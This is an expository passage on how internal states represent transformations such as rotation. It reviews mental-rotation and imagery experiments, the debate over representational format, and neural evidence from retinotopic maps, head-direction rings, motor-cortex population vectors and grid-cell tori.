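Linearity also constrains the assignment of days to points less when there are few states and many dimensions. In the plane of the weekday circle, no linear map performs the scrambled step. But if a hidden state has thousands of dimensions, the vectors for seven scattered points will normally be linearly independent. Then for each of the 5,040 possible assignments, some linear map performs the step, so finding one that fits all seven days is no evidence that the assignment is correct.

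If a map from hidden states to some structure also works on an untrained network, its success doesn't depend on training. Shuffling the labels tests whether the map would fit any structure. The choice of rival structures also matters. For example, a map to countries' real capitals is weak evidence of what the states represent until someone has also tried the cities that word statistics would suggest as capitals.

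It is harder to predict new cases correctly through flexibility alone than to fit known ones. If the days of the week lie on the k = 1 circle, the steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday fully determine the linear map in the plane, which can then be tested on the other five steps. If the seven days are scattered in a large space, a linear map fitted to four steps is still almost unconstrained on the other three.

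## Response-time experiments on mental rotation and imagined changes of viewpoint

Researchers can read a network's hidden states and fit maps to them. The psychologists who first tested these ideas on people could not observe internal states directly, but they could measure how long a person took to answer a question. A process with more steps usually takes longer, so response times give some information about what happens between the question and the answer. In the early 1970s, Shepard and his students used response times to study how people compare objects in different orientations.

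### Comparing two drawings

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, gave eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each. Every drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face to form an arm with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object twice, and the other half showed an object and its mirror image, usually in a different orientation. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different". An object and its mirror image have arms of the same lengths and the same number of bends, so participants couldn't tell them apart by finding a feature that only one had.

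The two objects in each "same" pair differed in orientation by 0° to 180°, in steps of 20°. For half of these pairs, Shepard and Metzler turned a copy of the drawing on the page. For the rest, they turned the object itself about a vertical axis, so that parts of it swung towards or away from the viewer. This rotation in depth changes the drawing much more, because it alters the lengths of lines and the angles between them.

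The average time for a correct "same" answer rose from about 1 second at 0° to between 4 and 6 seconds at 180°, depending on the person. The time rose linearly with the angle for every participant and both kinds of rotation, with no significant curvature. Shepard and Metzler put the average speed at roughly 60° per second, although a rise of 3 to 5 seconds over 180° implies speeds between 36° and 60° per second. Only 3.2% of the answers were wrong.

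Rotation in depth took no longer than rotation on the page. If people had mentally manipulated the lines of the drawings, the depth pairs should have taken longer. The equal times suggest that they rotated the objects in three dimensions, as the participants reported. They also said they could not turn the imagined object faster than a certain speed.

A straight line means that, after we subtract the second or so that people need even at 0°, the time for 100° equals the time for 40° plus the time for 60°. We would expect this if a rotation by 100° consists of a rotation by 40° followed by one by 60°. But additive times don't prove that the operations compose this way, because a system that looked up the answer in a table and then waited one second for every 60° would produce the same line without rotating anything.

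### Testing the states in between

Better evidence comes from experiments in which people rotate an image before the test object appears. Cooper and Shepard (1973), in *The time required to prepare for a rotated stimulus*, showed eight people letters and numerals in six orientations, 60° apart, and asked whether each character was normal or mirror-reversed. Without advance information, people took about 500 milliseconds for upright characters and 1,000 milliseconds for upside-down ones. A character tilted 60° to the left took about as long as one tilted 60° to the right, so people apparently turned it upright by the shorter route. If they had rotated in one direction only, a tilt of 300° would have taken the longest.

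In other trials, participants first saw an upright outline of the coming character for two seconds, then an arrow that pointed to where its top would be. When the arrow stayed on for one second, they answered in about 400 milliseconds at every orientation. When it stayed on for 700 milliseconds, they slowed again at the larger angles, and at 100 milliseconds their response time rose with angle about as steeply as it did without advance information. Participants therefore needed more time to prepare for larger rotations.

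Cooper and Shepard compared this with a condition in which the outline was already tilted, so participants had nothing to rotate. The times again hardly varied with orientation, and they were only about 20 milliseconds shorter than after the one-second arrow. The two conditions correspond to the two routes of the commuting square. With the tilted outline, the experimenters turn the character and the participant encodes the result, whereas with the arrow, the participant encodes the upright character and turns it internally. Both routes leave the participant almost equally ready for the test, although this doesn't prove that the internal states are identical.

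Cooper (1976), in *Demonstration of a mental analog of an external rotation*, applied the same idea to the middle of a rotation. She had estimated from earlier experiments how fast each of her six participants mentally rotated each of several irregular polygons. She showed a participant one polygon in a familiar orientation, then an empty circle in which the participant imagined the polygon turning clockwise. At some point a test shape appeared, and the participant decided whether it was the original polygon or its mirror image.

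Cooper used the estimated speeds to choose when to show the test shape. In the earlier work, these participants had taken an average of 1.74 milliseconds per degree. At that speed, the imagined polygon would reach 120° after about 209 milliseconds, so a test shape shown then at 120° would be in the expected orientation.

Participants answered these expected tests in a little over half a second, and average times differed by at most 32 milliseconds across orientations. When the test shape appeared in some other orientation, the time increased by 1.59 milliseconds for every degree it was rotated from the expected one. This increase shows that people had not simply learned features of the polygons that look the same from every angle, because such features would have made unexpected orientations just as easy.

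Some of the expected tests fell halfway between the orientations the participants had practised, which were 60° apart. Cooper had not told them that other orientations would occur, yet they answered just as quickly at these new ones. If they had been calling up one familiar view after another, they should have been slower at the new orientations.

The results support the claim that, on the way from one orientation to another, the internal process passes through a state that prepares the person for the orientation in between, at about the right time. Cooper notes that the process might still jump in steps of up to 30°, because she tested nothing finer. She also leaves open whether the internal states share the structure of the object. Her claim requires only that each state prepares the person for one object in one orientation.

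The response times define a kind of distance between states, measured by how long the process takes to get from one to the other. This distance matches the angle, but it need not match the distance between patterns of activity. On the k = 2 weekday circle, Thursday is one of Monday's nearest neighbours, but a system that advances one day at a time needs three steps to get there. Its response times would reflect the order of the week rather than the arrangement of the points.

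### Explanations without a rotating image

Several psychologists proposed that people do these tasks in another way. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter tracked eye movements during a version of Shepard and Metzler's task. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation*, they argued that people compare the two drawings feature by feature and look back and forth more often when the orientations differ more, which would account for the extra time. This explanation works less well for the experiments with letters and polygons, because those participants never saw two drawings at once.

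Zenon Pylyshyn doubted that people rotate an image as a whole. In 1979 he reported that the apparent speed of rotation depended on the complexity of the figure and on how hard the comparison was. If people turned a whole picture, its content shouldn't affect the speed. The earlier experiments also found different speeds. Cooper's 1.59 milliseconds per degree, or about 630° per second, is ten times Shepard and Metzler's speed, though her participants had much more practice with their shapes and only had to rotate them in the plane.

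Evidence in the other direction comes from Cooper and Peter Podgorny, who found that people recognised polygons with 24 corners as quickly as polygons with 6. Anderson (1978) questioned this evidence in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*. Cooper and Podgorny had moved more corners in the more complex polygons to keep the wrong answers equally similar to the right ones at every level of complexity, so a participant could notice the difference while remembering a smaller share of the corners.

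Pylyshyn also argued that people who imagine a rotation draw on what they know about real rotations. They know that a larger turn takes longer, so they take longer to imagine it. Participants may also try to produce the result they think the experimenter wants. This concern applies most to studies that, like Cooper's, tell people to imagine something turning. Shepard and Metzler gave no such instruction, yet their participants described mental rotation afterwards. It is also hard to see how a wish to please could have made Cooper's participants as quick at orientations they hadn't practised as at those they had. Knowledge about rotation may well guide the process, but it must still put the person into the right state at the right time.

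People who have been blind from birth also show the effect, presumably because they rotate a shape they remember from touch. So even if the process is a rotation, we can't conclude from the response times that it works on something like a picture.

### Hinton's cube

In mental rotation experiments, people make a simple decision about a shape. In *Some Demonstrations of the Effects of Structural Descriptions in Mental Imagery*, Hinton (1979) instead asked people where the parts of an object end up. He didn't think response times could show whether the internal states are spatial copies of the object.

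In his main task, people imagined a wire cube on a table with one face towards them. They then imagined tilting it until the long diagonal from the bottom front left corner to the top back right corner was vertical, so that the cube stood on one corner. With a fingertip marking the top corner, they had to point to the others.

Hinton tried this on over twenty people, many of whom worked in vision research. Only one gave the right answer. Most pointed to four corners, often in a horizontal square halfway up, and only a few realised that there must be six. The six form a zigzag ring, alternating between one third and two thirds of the way up the diagonal.

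If people could rotate an internal copy of the cube, they should be able to inspect it afterwards and find the ring. Hinton concluded that a mental image includes a *structural description*, which lists an object's parts and their relations to chosen directions, such as the object's own top and bottom. We normally describe a cube as a square top and a square bottom joined by four upright edges. When the cube stands on a corner, none of its edges is vertical, so this description no longer helps.

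He tested other explanations with easier variants. People did better when the tilt kept the front face of the cube facing them, because they could work out that face's new position in two dimensions. They also did better with only three connected edges of the cube, though most who succeeded said they had rebuilt the figure in its new position rather than rotated it. Complexity therefore contributes to the difficulty, but the number of parts can't be the only problem, because many people found the whole cube in its usual position easier to imagine than the three edges.

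A few people pictured the cube as two horizontal diamonds, one above the other, and tipped the pair backwards until the correct corners were in line. This let them point to roughly where the corners were. But even after imagining this rotation, they didn't notice that the corners formed a zigzag ring, or that some corners from different diamonds were at the same height.

These were informal demonstrations, and they don't contradict the earlier experiments. Shepard and Metzler's participants could look at both drawings throughout, and they only needed rotations about the vertical or their line of sight, whereas Hinton's cube has to tilt about an oblique axis. Metzler found in 1973 that people rotate an object more easily about an axis aligned with one of the object's main directions. A copy of the object in the head should rotate equally well about any axis, but in a structural description,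 a rotation about a main direction leaves that direction unchanged, so fewer values need updating.

How easily people can imagine folding an object also depends on how they describe it. Hinton's zigzag ring can be seen as a crown with three triangular flaps that point up and outwards. Many people could easily imagine the flaps folding down until the crown was upside down. They found the same movement extremely hard to imagine when they saw the ring as a tilted rectangle with a flap on each side. In this second description, the parts change shape as well as orientation.

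### Gradual change in a description

Defenders of mental pictures replied that a description should not need to change gradually. Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz pointed out that a description in words such as "left" and "above" should be especially easy to turn by 180°, since every term becomes its opposite. A turn of 45° should be harder, yet people are faster at 45° than at 180°.

Anderson answered that the picture theory has the same problem. Kosslyn and Steven Shwartz had written a computer model that represented an image as a set of points and rotated the points in small steps. But a computer can calculate the points' new positions after a 180° rotation as quickly as after a 10° one. The model rotated images gradually because its designers chose that method, and designers of a descriptive model could make the same choice.

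Levin (1981), in *Continuous Processing with Symbolic Memory Representations*, argued that the experiments are evidence for continuous *processes*, and that many people had mistaken them for evidence of continuous *representations*. A good model should also explain why people cannot skip the orientations in between.

His own model has separate symbols for only four orientations, north, east, south and west, each with a variable level of activity. When north and east are equally active, the model represents the direction halfway between them. As north fades and east grows stronger, the represented direction turns smoothly from north to east. The model thus applies a continuous process to a discrete set of symbols.

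The activities also influence one another, so a change takes time to spread through the system, which gives the model a maximum speed. If the orientation of a whole object changes too quickly, its parts lag behind and the object becomes distorted. At still higher speeds, it blurs. Levin compares these stages to what people report when they see alternating pictures of an object that seems to rotate too fast.

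Hinton gave a similar explanation. He suggested attaching continuously variable numbers, such as angles, to a structural description. If feedback loops in the brain keep these numbers consistent with each other, the numbers must change gradually. Funt (1983) instead derived the linear rise in response time with angle from the constraints on many processors working in parallel. Each account explains gradual rotation without assuming a picture in the head, so we can't use gradual rotation to choose between them.

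### How a process can compensate for a format

Anderson built a general argument from these observations. A theory of imagery has three processes. Encoding (E) turns what a person sees into an internal state, transformation (T) turns one internal state into another, and decoding (D) turns a state into a response. An experimenter observes only the input, the response and the time between them.

Suppose that a rival theory uses a different format, and that f translates each state of the first theory into a state of the second without merging any two. The translation must also be reversible by some definite procedure, f⁻¹. The rival theory can then use the processes

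E\* = f ∘ E,  T\* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹,  D\* = D ∘ f⁻¹

where the process on the right acts first. To transform a state, the rival system translates it into the old format, applies the old transformation and translates the result back. As with the change of coordinates in the previous section, behaviour stays the same.

Anderson adds that the rival can also match the response times, as long as each new step takes as long as the old one. The formula for T\* contains three operations where the original has one, so these operations may have to run faster to take the same total time. In 1978 nobody knew enough about the brain to rule that out, and in practice a simpler version of T\* often exists.

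He used the example of rotated letters to show this. In one theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, and in the other, it stores a list of statements about the letter's lines.

| | Grid | List of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Copy the letter as it appears | Find its lines, their lengths and the angles between them |
| One step of rotation | Move the filled squares by a small angle | Change the recorded angles of the letter's points by the same amount |
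| Decision | Count how many squares match a stored upright letter | Compare the list with a stored list |

The second theory would, by the formula, have to rebuild the grid, rotate it and describe it again at every step. But this would only change some angles, which the system can do directly. Anderson thought the list was, if anything, the more plausible of the two.

He concluded that behaviour alone can't establish whether an internal state is a picture or a description. Behavioural experiments can only test a format together with the processes that use it. Such tests still rule out a great deal, since most combinations of format and process make wrong predictions, and at the time no model accounted for all the results on imagery.

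Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accused Anderson of five fallacies and argued that his theorem did not support his conclusions. Anderson replied to him and to Pylyshyn in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). The most vulnerable step in Anderson's argument is the assumption that a system can translate in both directions within the time for a single step. We can't simply assume this if we know how fast the system can carry out its basic operations.

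Anderson himself allowed for other kinds of evidence. He thought that direct observation of the brain could settle the question in principle, but that it was unlikely to do so in practice. Neuroscientists have since recorded brain activity during mental rotation, and a network's hidden states can be inspected directly. He also thought that efficiency could show whether people use more than one format. Suppose that people process spatial material much faster than verbal material. If both were in the same format, the system would have to hold back its fast processes whenever the material was verbal, which would be wasteful. Even so, such evidence might show only that two formats exist, not what they are.

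### What timing can still decide

Two representations can contain the same information and still differ in how easily a system can use it. Simon, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation*, called two representations *informationally equivalent* if each can be constructed from the other without loss, and *computationally equivalent* if a system can also draw the same conclusions from both with about the same amount of computation.

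Simon's example is a rectangle ABCD whose side AB is twice as long as BC. A line EF joins the midpoints of the two long sides, and another line joins the opposite corners A and C. To find out whether the lines cross inside the rectangle, we could write a proof from the axioms of geometry, calculate the answer from the coordinates of the points, or draw the figure and look. All three methods start from the same information, but most people find the drawing by far the easiest.

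However, people can read less from an imagined drawing than from one on paper. Simon asked people to add a line from B to F in their heads. Most could say whether this line's midpoint, J, lies closer to the new crossing point, H, than F does. Fewer than half could say that HF is exactly twice as long as JH, which they could have measured on paper with a ruler.

Simon's extended form of computational equivalence allows one system to be slower than another by the same factor on every task, as an old computer might be slower than a newer model with the same design. We can therefore infer little about the format from the speed of 60° per second alone. Comparing tasks is more informative. Shepard and Metzler found that rotation in depth took no longer than rotation on the page, which is evidence against a process that needs many more steps to rotate in depth.

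Simon defined a representation as a way of organising data together with the operations a system can perform quickly on it, which makes his position compatible with Anderson's. Timing can provide evidence about which operations are fast, but it can't separate a format from its operations. In the terms used for networks, timing is more direct evidence about algebraic correspondence than about the geometry of the states.

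Neural networks offer less of this kind of evidence. A network that passes every image through the same number of layers takes as many steps for a 180° rotation as for a 20° one, so a flat response-time curve wouldn't show that it recognises objects without rotating them.

### Turning the object or moving the viewer

You can get the same new view of a scene by rotating the scene or by moving around it. For example, you might be sitting on the south side of a round table with a lamp on its north side, a cup on the east, a book on the south and a plate on the west. If someone rotates the table a quarter turn clockwise, as seen from above, the cup ends up in front of you and the lamp on your right. If you instead walk a quarter of the way around the table anticlockwise, to the east side, the objects end up in the same positions relative to you.

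We can write this as an equation. Let x be the position of an object relative to the centre of the table, and let V be the rotation that gives the viewer's place around it. The object's position as the viewer sees it is V⁻¹x. Turning the table by R changes x to Rx. Moving the viewer by the opposite rotation changes V to R⁻¹V. The results are the same:

V⁻¹(Rx) = (R⁻¹V)⁻¹x

Imagining an array of objects turning and imagining oneself moving around it are not equally hard, as they would be if people stored only what they see and had one operation for changing it. In the 1970s Janellen Huttenlocher and Clark Presson asked children to do both. When the children had to choose a picture of the resulting view, they found it easier to imagine the array turning. When they had to say which object would be in a particular position, such as on their left, they found it easier to imagine themselves moving.

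Adults show a similar advantage for imagining the viewer moving when they have to report positions. Maryjane Wraga, Sarah Creem and Dennis Proffitt reported in 2000 that people answered faster and made fewer errors when they imagined moving themselves than when they imagined the array turning, whether they stood outside the array or inside it. The advantage persisted when a single object replaced the array. It was somewhat smaller when the object had a familiar layout, and it nearly disappeared when people could feel the object turn.

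One explanation is that people remember where things are in the room. If you imagine walking around the table, the lamp, cup, book and plate keep their places, and you only need to change your own position. If you imagine the table turning, all four change places. You could still update them with a single number if you stored the arrangement as one unit with one orientation. This may be why a familiar object helps, since people already know how its parts fit together. The explanation would also fit Hinton's view that a transformation is easier when fewer values in the description have to change.

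The explanation doesn't by itself account for the children's difficulty with pictures. A picture of the view from the other side of the table may conflict with what a child can see from her seat, whereas a question about one object requires her to work out only one position. The order of difficulty therefore depends on how people have to use the result, as well as on the transformation.

People also choose different strategies. In 1985 Just and Carpenter used a mental coordinate system to explain performance on a test in which people decide whether two drawings could show the same lettered cube. Their computer models could turn the cube about axes through the centres of its faces, or about another axis chosen to suit the problem. The models could also keep the cube still and change the imagined viewpoint, or compare descriptions that don't depend on orientation.

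The amount of rotation a person has to imagine depends on the axes they use. A quarter turn of a cube about one face axis, followed by a quarter turn about another, has the same result as a single 120° turn about a long diagonal. Someone who imagines the two quarter turns rotates the cube through 180° in total instead of 120°, which takes 50% longer at the same speed. Anyone who plots response time against "the angle between the objects" therefore assumes that everyone imagines the same rotations.

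The difference between moving the object and moving the viewer is evidence against a process that stores only the current view and applies the same rotation in both cases. People seem to keep track of at least two things, where the objects are and where they themselves are, and to change one or the other. To test a commuting square for such a system, we have to specify whether the objects or the viewer moved, even when the final view is identical. The difference between the two cases doesn't show whether people use pictures, descriptions or something else, since Anderson's argument applies here too.

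## Recordings from brains: physical maps, rings and tori of activity

Response times measure how long an internal process takes, but recordings from the brain show some of the states it passes through. The first psychologists to look for structure in the brain were from the Gestalt school, which Max Wertheimer, Kurt Koffka and Wolfgang Köhler founded in Germany in the early twentieth century. They expected to find that structure in the tissue itself.

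### Köhler's brain fields

In 1912 Wertheimer published experiments in which he flashed two lines in different places, one after the other. At the right interval, people saw a single line move across. He suggested that they saw this because activity in the brain spread from the place excited by the first line to the place excited by the second, in something like a short circuit.

Köhler turned this idea into a general principle. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Wolfgang Köhler* (2002), he believed that the spatial order we experience has the same structure as the brain processes underlying it. He thought these processes were electric currents flowing through the tissue across many cells. On this view, the world looks as it does because the currents in the visual cortex have that structure.

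Köhler's claim is about how things look, which can differ from how they are. Luchins and Luchins (1999), in *Isomorphism in Gestalt Theory*, cite his view that where the two differ, the cortex seems to agree with perception. If two equal lines look unequal, the corresponding currents should be unequal too. He expected a match only on a large scale, since the visual field looks continuous although the brain consists of separate cells. Luchins and Luchins add that the Gestalt psychologists required the structures to be similar, but not that their elements match one to one, so they used "isomorphism" more loosely than mathematicians do. Vernazzani, in *Psychoneural Isomorphism*, notes that Köhler never clearly defined the term. Köhler called the principle a postulate in one book and a hypothesis that needed repeated testing in a later work.

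The currents made the idea testable. Köhler reasoned that a current would alter the conductivity of the tissue and so divert later currents. Staring at one figure should therefore shift the apparent position of the next. He and Hans Wallach found such after-effects, but according to the memoir, isomorphism is probably not the best explanation for them. In 1949 he and Richard Held recorded currents through electrodes on the back of the scalp. The current changed direction in time with an object moving back and forth. The currents therefore follow what a person is looking at, but Köhler could never prove that they produce the perception.

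In 1951 Karl Lashley and two colleagues tried to disrupt the currents by putting strips of gold foil and gold pins into the visual cortex of monkeys, as Hunt and MacIver (2026) describe in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*. Metal conducts electricity much better than brain tissue, so the currents should have taken new paths and distorted what the monkeys saw. Lashley's team found no loss of visual function and concluded that such currents were not important. In 1955 Roger Sperry and his colleagues made many cuts in the visual cortex of cats and inserted metal wires. In other cats they inserted plates of mica, which blocks currents. The cats largely kept their ability to distinguish similar shapes.

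Hunt and MacIver, who favour electromagnetic theories of consciousness, object that the relevant fields pervade the whole tissue, so a few pieces of metal would not have removed them. They also cite an experiment in which slow waves of activity crossed a cut up to 400 micrometres wide, which signals between connected cells could not have crossed. But Köhler's theory requires fields that have the shape of the percept, not just fields that influence cells, and metal should change a field's shape even if it leaves most of the field in place.

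These experiments are evidence against a match that depends on the shape of currents flowing through the tissue, but not against a match between the world and the firing rates of cells. If we treat the internal state as a list of firing rates, just as a hidden state is a list of activations, the distance between two states doesn't depend on where the cells are or what lies between them.

### The logarithmic map of the retina

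The cortex contains a physical map of the retina. Neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring points in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process them. The centre of gaze takes up far more of the map than the edges of the visual field do. In 1977 Eric Schwartz proposed that the map is roughly logarithmic.

We can describe a point in the visual field by its distance r from the centre of gaze, in degrees of visual angle, and its direction θ around that centre. The complex number z = re^(iθ) combines the two, and its logarithm is

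w = log z = ln r + iθ

On the cortical map, ln r is therefore one coordinate and θ the other. Circles around the centre of gaze become parallel lines, and rays from the centre become parallel lines perpendicular to them. Roger Tootell and colleagues made this visible in 1982 by injecting a macaque with a radioactive sugar, which active cells absorb, and showing it a flickering pattern of rays and logarithmically spaced rings. In the flattened cortex, the rays and rings appeared as roughly straight lines that crossed each other.

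The map distorts distances. Along a single ray, points 1° and 2° from the centre of gaze lie ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.693 apart on the map. Points at 10° and 11° are as far apart in the visual field, but only 0.095 apart on the map. Very small shapes still keep their proportions, because the map magnifies by the same factor, 1/r, in every direction from a given point.

Some operations become very simple, however. Enlarging an image by a factor m and turning it by an angle α multiplies z by a = me^(iα), and

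log(az) = log a + log z

Every point on the map therefore shifts by the same amount, ln m along one axis and α along the other. If the image doubles in size, the points at 1° and 2° move to 2° and 4°. Both shift by 0.693 on the map, so they stay 0.693 apart. When one enlargement follows another, their factors multiply and their shifts add. Every rotation or enlargement about the centre of gaze thus corresponds to a shift on the map, even though the map distorts most distances.

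Moving the image sideways has no such simple counterpart on the map. If the image slides outwards by 9°, the points at 1° and 2° move to 10° and 11°. On the map, the first point shifts by 2.30 and the second by 1.70. Some operation on the map still matches the slide, because the map sends different points to different places, but it moves each point by a different amount.

The logarithm also fails near the centre of gaze, where it goes to minus infinity, so the map would need infinite cortex. Schwartz therefore replaced log z with log(z + a), where a is a small constant. The table compares the two formulas for points along the horizontal ray on one side, with a = 0.5°.

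| Distances from the centre of gaze | Gap with log z | Gap with log(z + 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1° and 0.2° | 0.693 | 0.154 |
| 1° and 2° | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| 2° and 4° | 0.693 | 0.588 |
| 10° and 20° | 0.693 | 0.669 |
| 10° and 11° | 0.095 | 0.091 |

In the first four rows, the outer point is twice as far from the centre as the inner one, so each gap is also the distance the inner point moves when the image doubles in size. With the corrected formula, doubling the image moves points far from the centre by almost 0.693 but hardly moves points close to it. Enlarging the image therefore produces a nearly uniform shift only at some distance from the centre of gaze.

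Rotation has a further problem, because each half of the brain receives only the opposite half of the visual field. When a turning image carries a point across the vertical midline, the point leaves the map in one hemisphere and reappears in the other, much as the step after Sunday runs off the end when the weekdays lie on a straight line. Cells in this area also respond to edges at particular orientations. Turning an image changes the orientation of its edges as well as their positions, so the new pattern of active cells isn't simply the old one shifted.

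When an image rotates in front of the eye, the pattern on the cortex shifts because the eye sends new signals. The map isn't evidence that the brain ever shifts the pattern by itself, for instance to recognise a tilted letter. A logarithmic map could make such a shift easy, but the extra space for the centre of gaze also has a simpler explanation, since the retina has far more receptors and output cells there.

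### Rings of cells and rings of activity

Each head-direction cell fires when an animal's head points in a particular direction, wherever the animal is. Headings form a circle, and turns from one heading to another add up and wrap around after 360°. In flies, the part of the brain that represents heading is physically shaped like a ring.

Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman (2015) fixed a fly's head under a microscope and let the fly walk on a floating ball, whose rotation controlled a simple visual scene around it. As the fly turned, a single patch of activity moved around the ring in its brain. This movement had a fixed relation to turning, but the patch's position for a given heading varied from fly to fly, so no place on the ring stands for north by itself.

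In darkness the patch still moved when the fly turned, although errors built up. The conditions with and without a visible landmark resemble the two routes of the commuting square. With a landmark, the fly can encode its new heading from what it sees, but in darkness it must apply an operation to its old state. In 2017 two research groups identified cells that do this. They receive signals from one part of the ring and send them to a neighbouring part. One set pushes the patch clockwise and another pushes it anticlockwise, and when the fly turns, one set becomes more active than the other. The brain therefore contains a mechanism that carries out the operation, as well as states that can be described as rotations of each other.

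Mammals have no such ring in the tissue; in rats and mice, cells that prefer similar headings aren't arranged in order around a circle. Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) instead looked for a ring in the activity of cells recorded from the mouse thalamus. They treated the firing rates at each moment as a point in a space with one axis for every cell, and the points formed a ring. They found it without using any information about where the mouse was facing, and equal turns of the head matched equal distances along it.

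The same ring was present during rapid eye movement sleep, when the mouse isn't turning its head. The senses can't be producing it then, so connections within the brain must keep the activity on the ring. A ring found only while the animal looks around would be weaker evidence for this, because the circular arrangement of the landmarks could also produce it.

Even a perfect ring of activity need not preserve straight-line distances. Suppose that 36 cells prefer headings 10° apart, and that at any moment six neighbouring cells fire at a rate of 1 while the rest are silent. A 10° turn switches one cell off and another on, which moves the state by √2, or 1.41 units. A 30° turn replaces three of the six cells and moves it by 2.45. A 60° turn replaces all six and moves it by 3.46, as does a 180° turn, so a similarity measure based on straight-line distance would treat headings 60° and 180° away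 as equally different. Shifting the activity by one cell still corresponds to exactly a 10° turn, and distance along the ring is still proportional to the angle turned.

### A rotating direction in motor cortex

In the head-direction system, the activity usually follows an actual turn of the head. In *Mental Rotation of the Neuronal Population Vector* (1989), Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues looked for a rotation that occurs only in the brain. They trained a rhesus monkey to move its arm in a direction 90° anticlockwise from a light, which changed position from trial to trial. They recorded cells in the motor cortex after the light appeared and before the arm moved.

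Most of these cells fire fastest for arm movements in one preferred direction. To combine their activity, the researchers drew an arrow for each cell in its preferred direction, whose length depended on how much the cell's firing rate had changed. The sum of the arrows is the *population vector*. It first pointed towards the light, then turned gradually anticlockwise until it pointed in the direction of the coming movement. It turned at an average of 732° per second, so the 90° turn would take about 123 milliseconds. This is not far from the speeds Cooper measured for people mentally rotating familiar polygons, though the species and tasks are too different for the agreement to mean much.

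The population vector can turn even if nothing in the brain rotates. Suppose activity for the direction of the light fades while activity for the direction of the movement grows. Halfway through, the two are equally strong and their sum points midway between them, 45° from each. The vector turns smoothly, much like the represented direction in Levin's model.

Under the two explanations, cells that prefer the direction halfway between should respond differently. In a model where each cell's response falls off as the cosine of the angle from its preferred direction, rotating a single arrow of length 1 from 0° to 90° raises the response of a cell that prefers 45° from 0.71 to 1, then lowers it back to 0.71. If one direction instead fades steadily while the other grows, that cell stays at 0.71 throughout, and the population vector shrinks to 0.71 of its length at the midpoint. Georgopoulos's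 group later reported a temporary increase in activity among such intermediate cells, which favours rotation. But Paul Cisek and Stephen Scott argued in 1999 that the vector's rotation has another interpretation. A 180° task would separate the explanations more sharply, because two equal arrows in opposite directions cancel out at the midpoint, while a rotating arrow keeps its length and passes through the angles in between.

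The population vector also reduces the activity of many cells to two numbers, using a formula the researchers chose. A turning vector shows that this summary passes through the intermediate directions in order, but does not establish whether the muscles or other brain areas respond to the same summary.

### How flat space and commuting movements lead to a torus

Grid cells, in a region near the hippocampus, fire at many places as an animal crosses a floor, and these places form a regular hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same group, or *module*, have patterns with the same spacing and orientation, each shifted by a different amount, so the activity of the whole module repeats whenever the animal moves by one full spacing.

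A module that repeats every 50 cm along a one-dimensional track would have the same internal state at 10 cm and 60 cm. A 20 cm step from these positions would take the animal to 30 cm or 80 cm, which also share a state. Merging positions in this way is compatible with adding steps, so the map from the track to the module is a homomorphism. It is not an isomorphism, because different positions share a state. A second module that repeats every 70 cm helps to tell these positions apart, since the two modules together repeat only every 350 cm.

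In two dimensions, the repeating unit is a tile of floor. When an animal walks off one edge of the tile, its neural activity continues as if it had entered from the opposite edge. Joining one pair of opposite edges makes a tube, and joining the tube's ends makes a torus. "The Principle of Isomorphism" (Xu and colleagues) explains why a code for position should have this form, and proposes more generally that the structure of a task constrains the topology of the neural activity that performs it.

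Their algebraic derivation starts from movements. A step north followed by a step east leads to the same place as the two steps in the opposite order, so the operations on the internal state should also commute. Write T_m for the operation that matches a movement m, and suppose that it leaves some state s unchanged. For any other movement n,

T_m(T_n s) = T_n(T_m s) = T_n s

so T_m also leaves unchanged the state that n leads to. If movements connect all the states, a movement that brings one state back to itself brings every state back to itself. That leaves three possibilities for a two-dimensional code. If no movement repeats the states, they form an endless plane. If they repeat in one direction only, they form an endless tube. If they repeat in two independent directions, they form a torus, and this is the only one of the three that is finite in extent. Xu and colleagues reach the same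 result from a theorem about groups, which says that every connected, compact group of continuous changes that commute is a torus of some dimension. (*Compact* means roughly that it is finite in extent and has no missing points.) For headings, where the only movements are turns, the theorem gives a ring.

The geometric derivation doesn't mention movements. It requires a surface that is flat when measured from within, as a sheet of paper stays flat in this sense when we roll it into a tube. The surface must also be compact and have no edges. The Gauss–Bonnet theorem relates the total curvature of such a surface to a whole number χ, the Euler characteristic:

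∫ K dA = 2πχ

Here K is the curvature at each point and dA is a small piece of area. If we divide the surface into polygons, χ is the number of corners − edges + faces. A cube, which has the topology of a sphere, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, so no closed surface with that topology can be flat everywhere. A flat closed surface needs χ = 0, which leaves only the torus and the Klein bottle. On a Klein bottle, a trip around the surface could swap left and right on an animal's map. Xu and colleagues rule out the Klein bottle by requiring left and right to stay consistent.

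Each derivation is sufficient alone, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that the brain pursues two separate goals. Both derivations depend on compactness, which they justify by noting that firing rates have a limit. A limit alone doesn't guarantee compactness, because a single cell with the rate x/(1 + x) could represent every distance x from zero upwards without ever exceeding 1. It would squeeze distant places closer and closer together, so noise would soon make them indistinguishable. To exclude such codes, we must also assume that the code represents all places equally well. The derivation from movements further assumes that the animal measures its steps in fixed directions such as north and east. "One step forward" and "turn left" don't commute, so the system needs a sense of heading before the argument applies.

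The torus describes the internal code rather than the box the rat moves in, which has walls. If the box is smaller than one tile, the rat's path covers only part of the torus. Distances on the torus match distances in the box only locally, because two places one grid spacing apart share a state even though places half a spacing apart have different ones.

Richard Gardner and colleagues tested the prediction in 2022 by recording from hundreds of grid cells at once in rats. They treated the activity at each moment as a point and looked for holes in the resulting cloud. Their method in effect grows a ball around each point and records which holes appear as the balls join up. Holes that remain over a wide range of ball sizes are probably part of the shape rather than noise. A torus has two independent loops, one the long way round and one around the tube, and one enclosed cavity. Individual modules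 showed this pattern while the rats explored and while they slept.

As with the head-direction ring, activity in sleep suggests that the brain's connections maintain the torus. But the method tests only topology, and a torus of states can exist without any mechanism that moves activity around it in proportion to the animal's steps. The match between positions on the torus and positions on the floor is separate evidence about that movement.

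### Rotated images and objects in visual cortex

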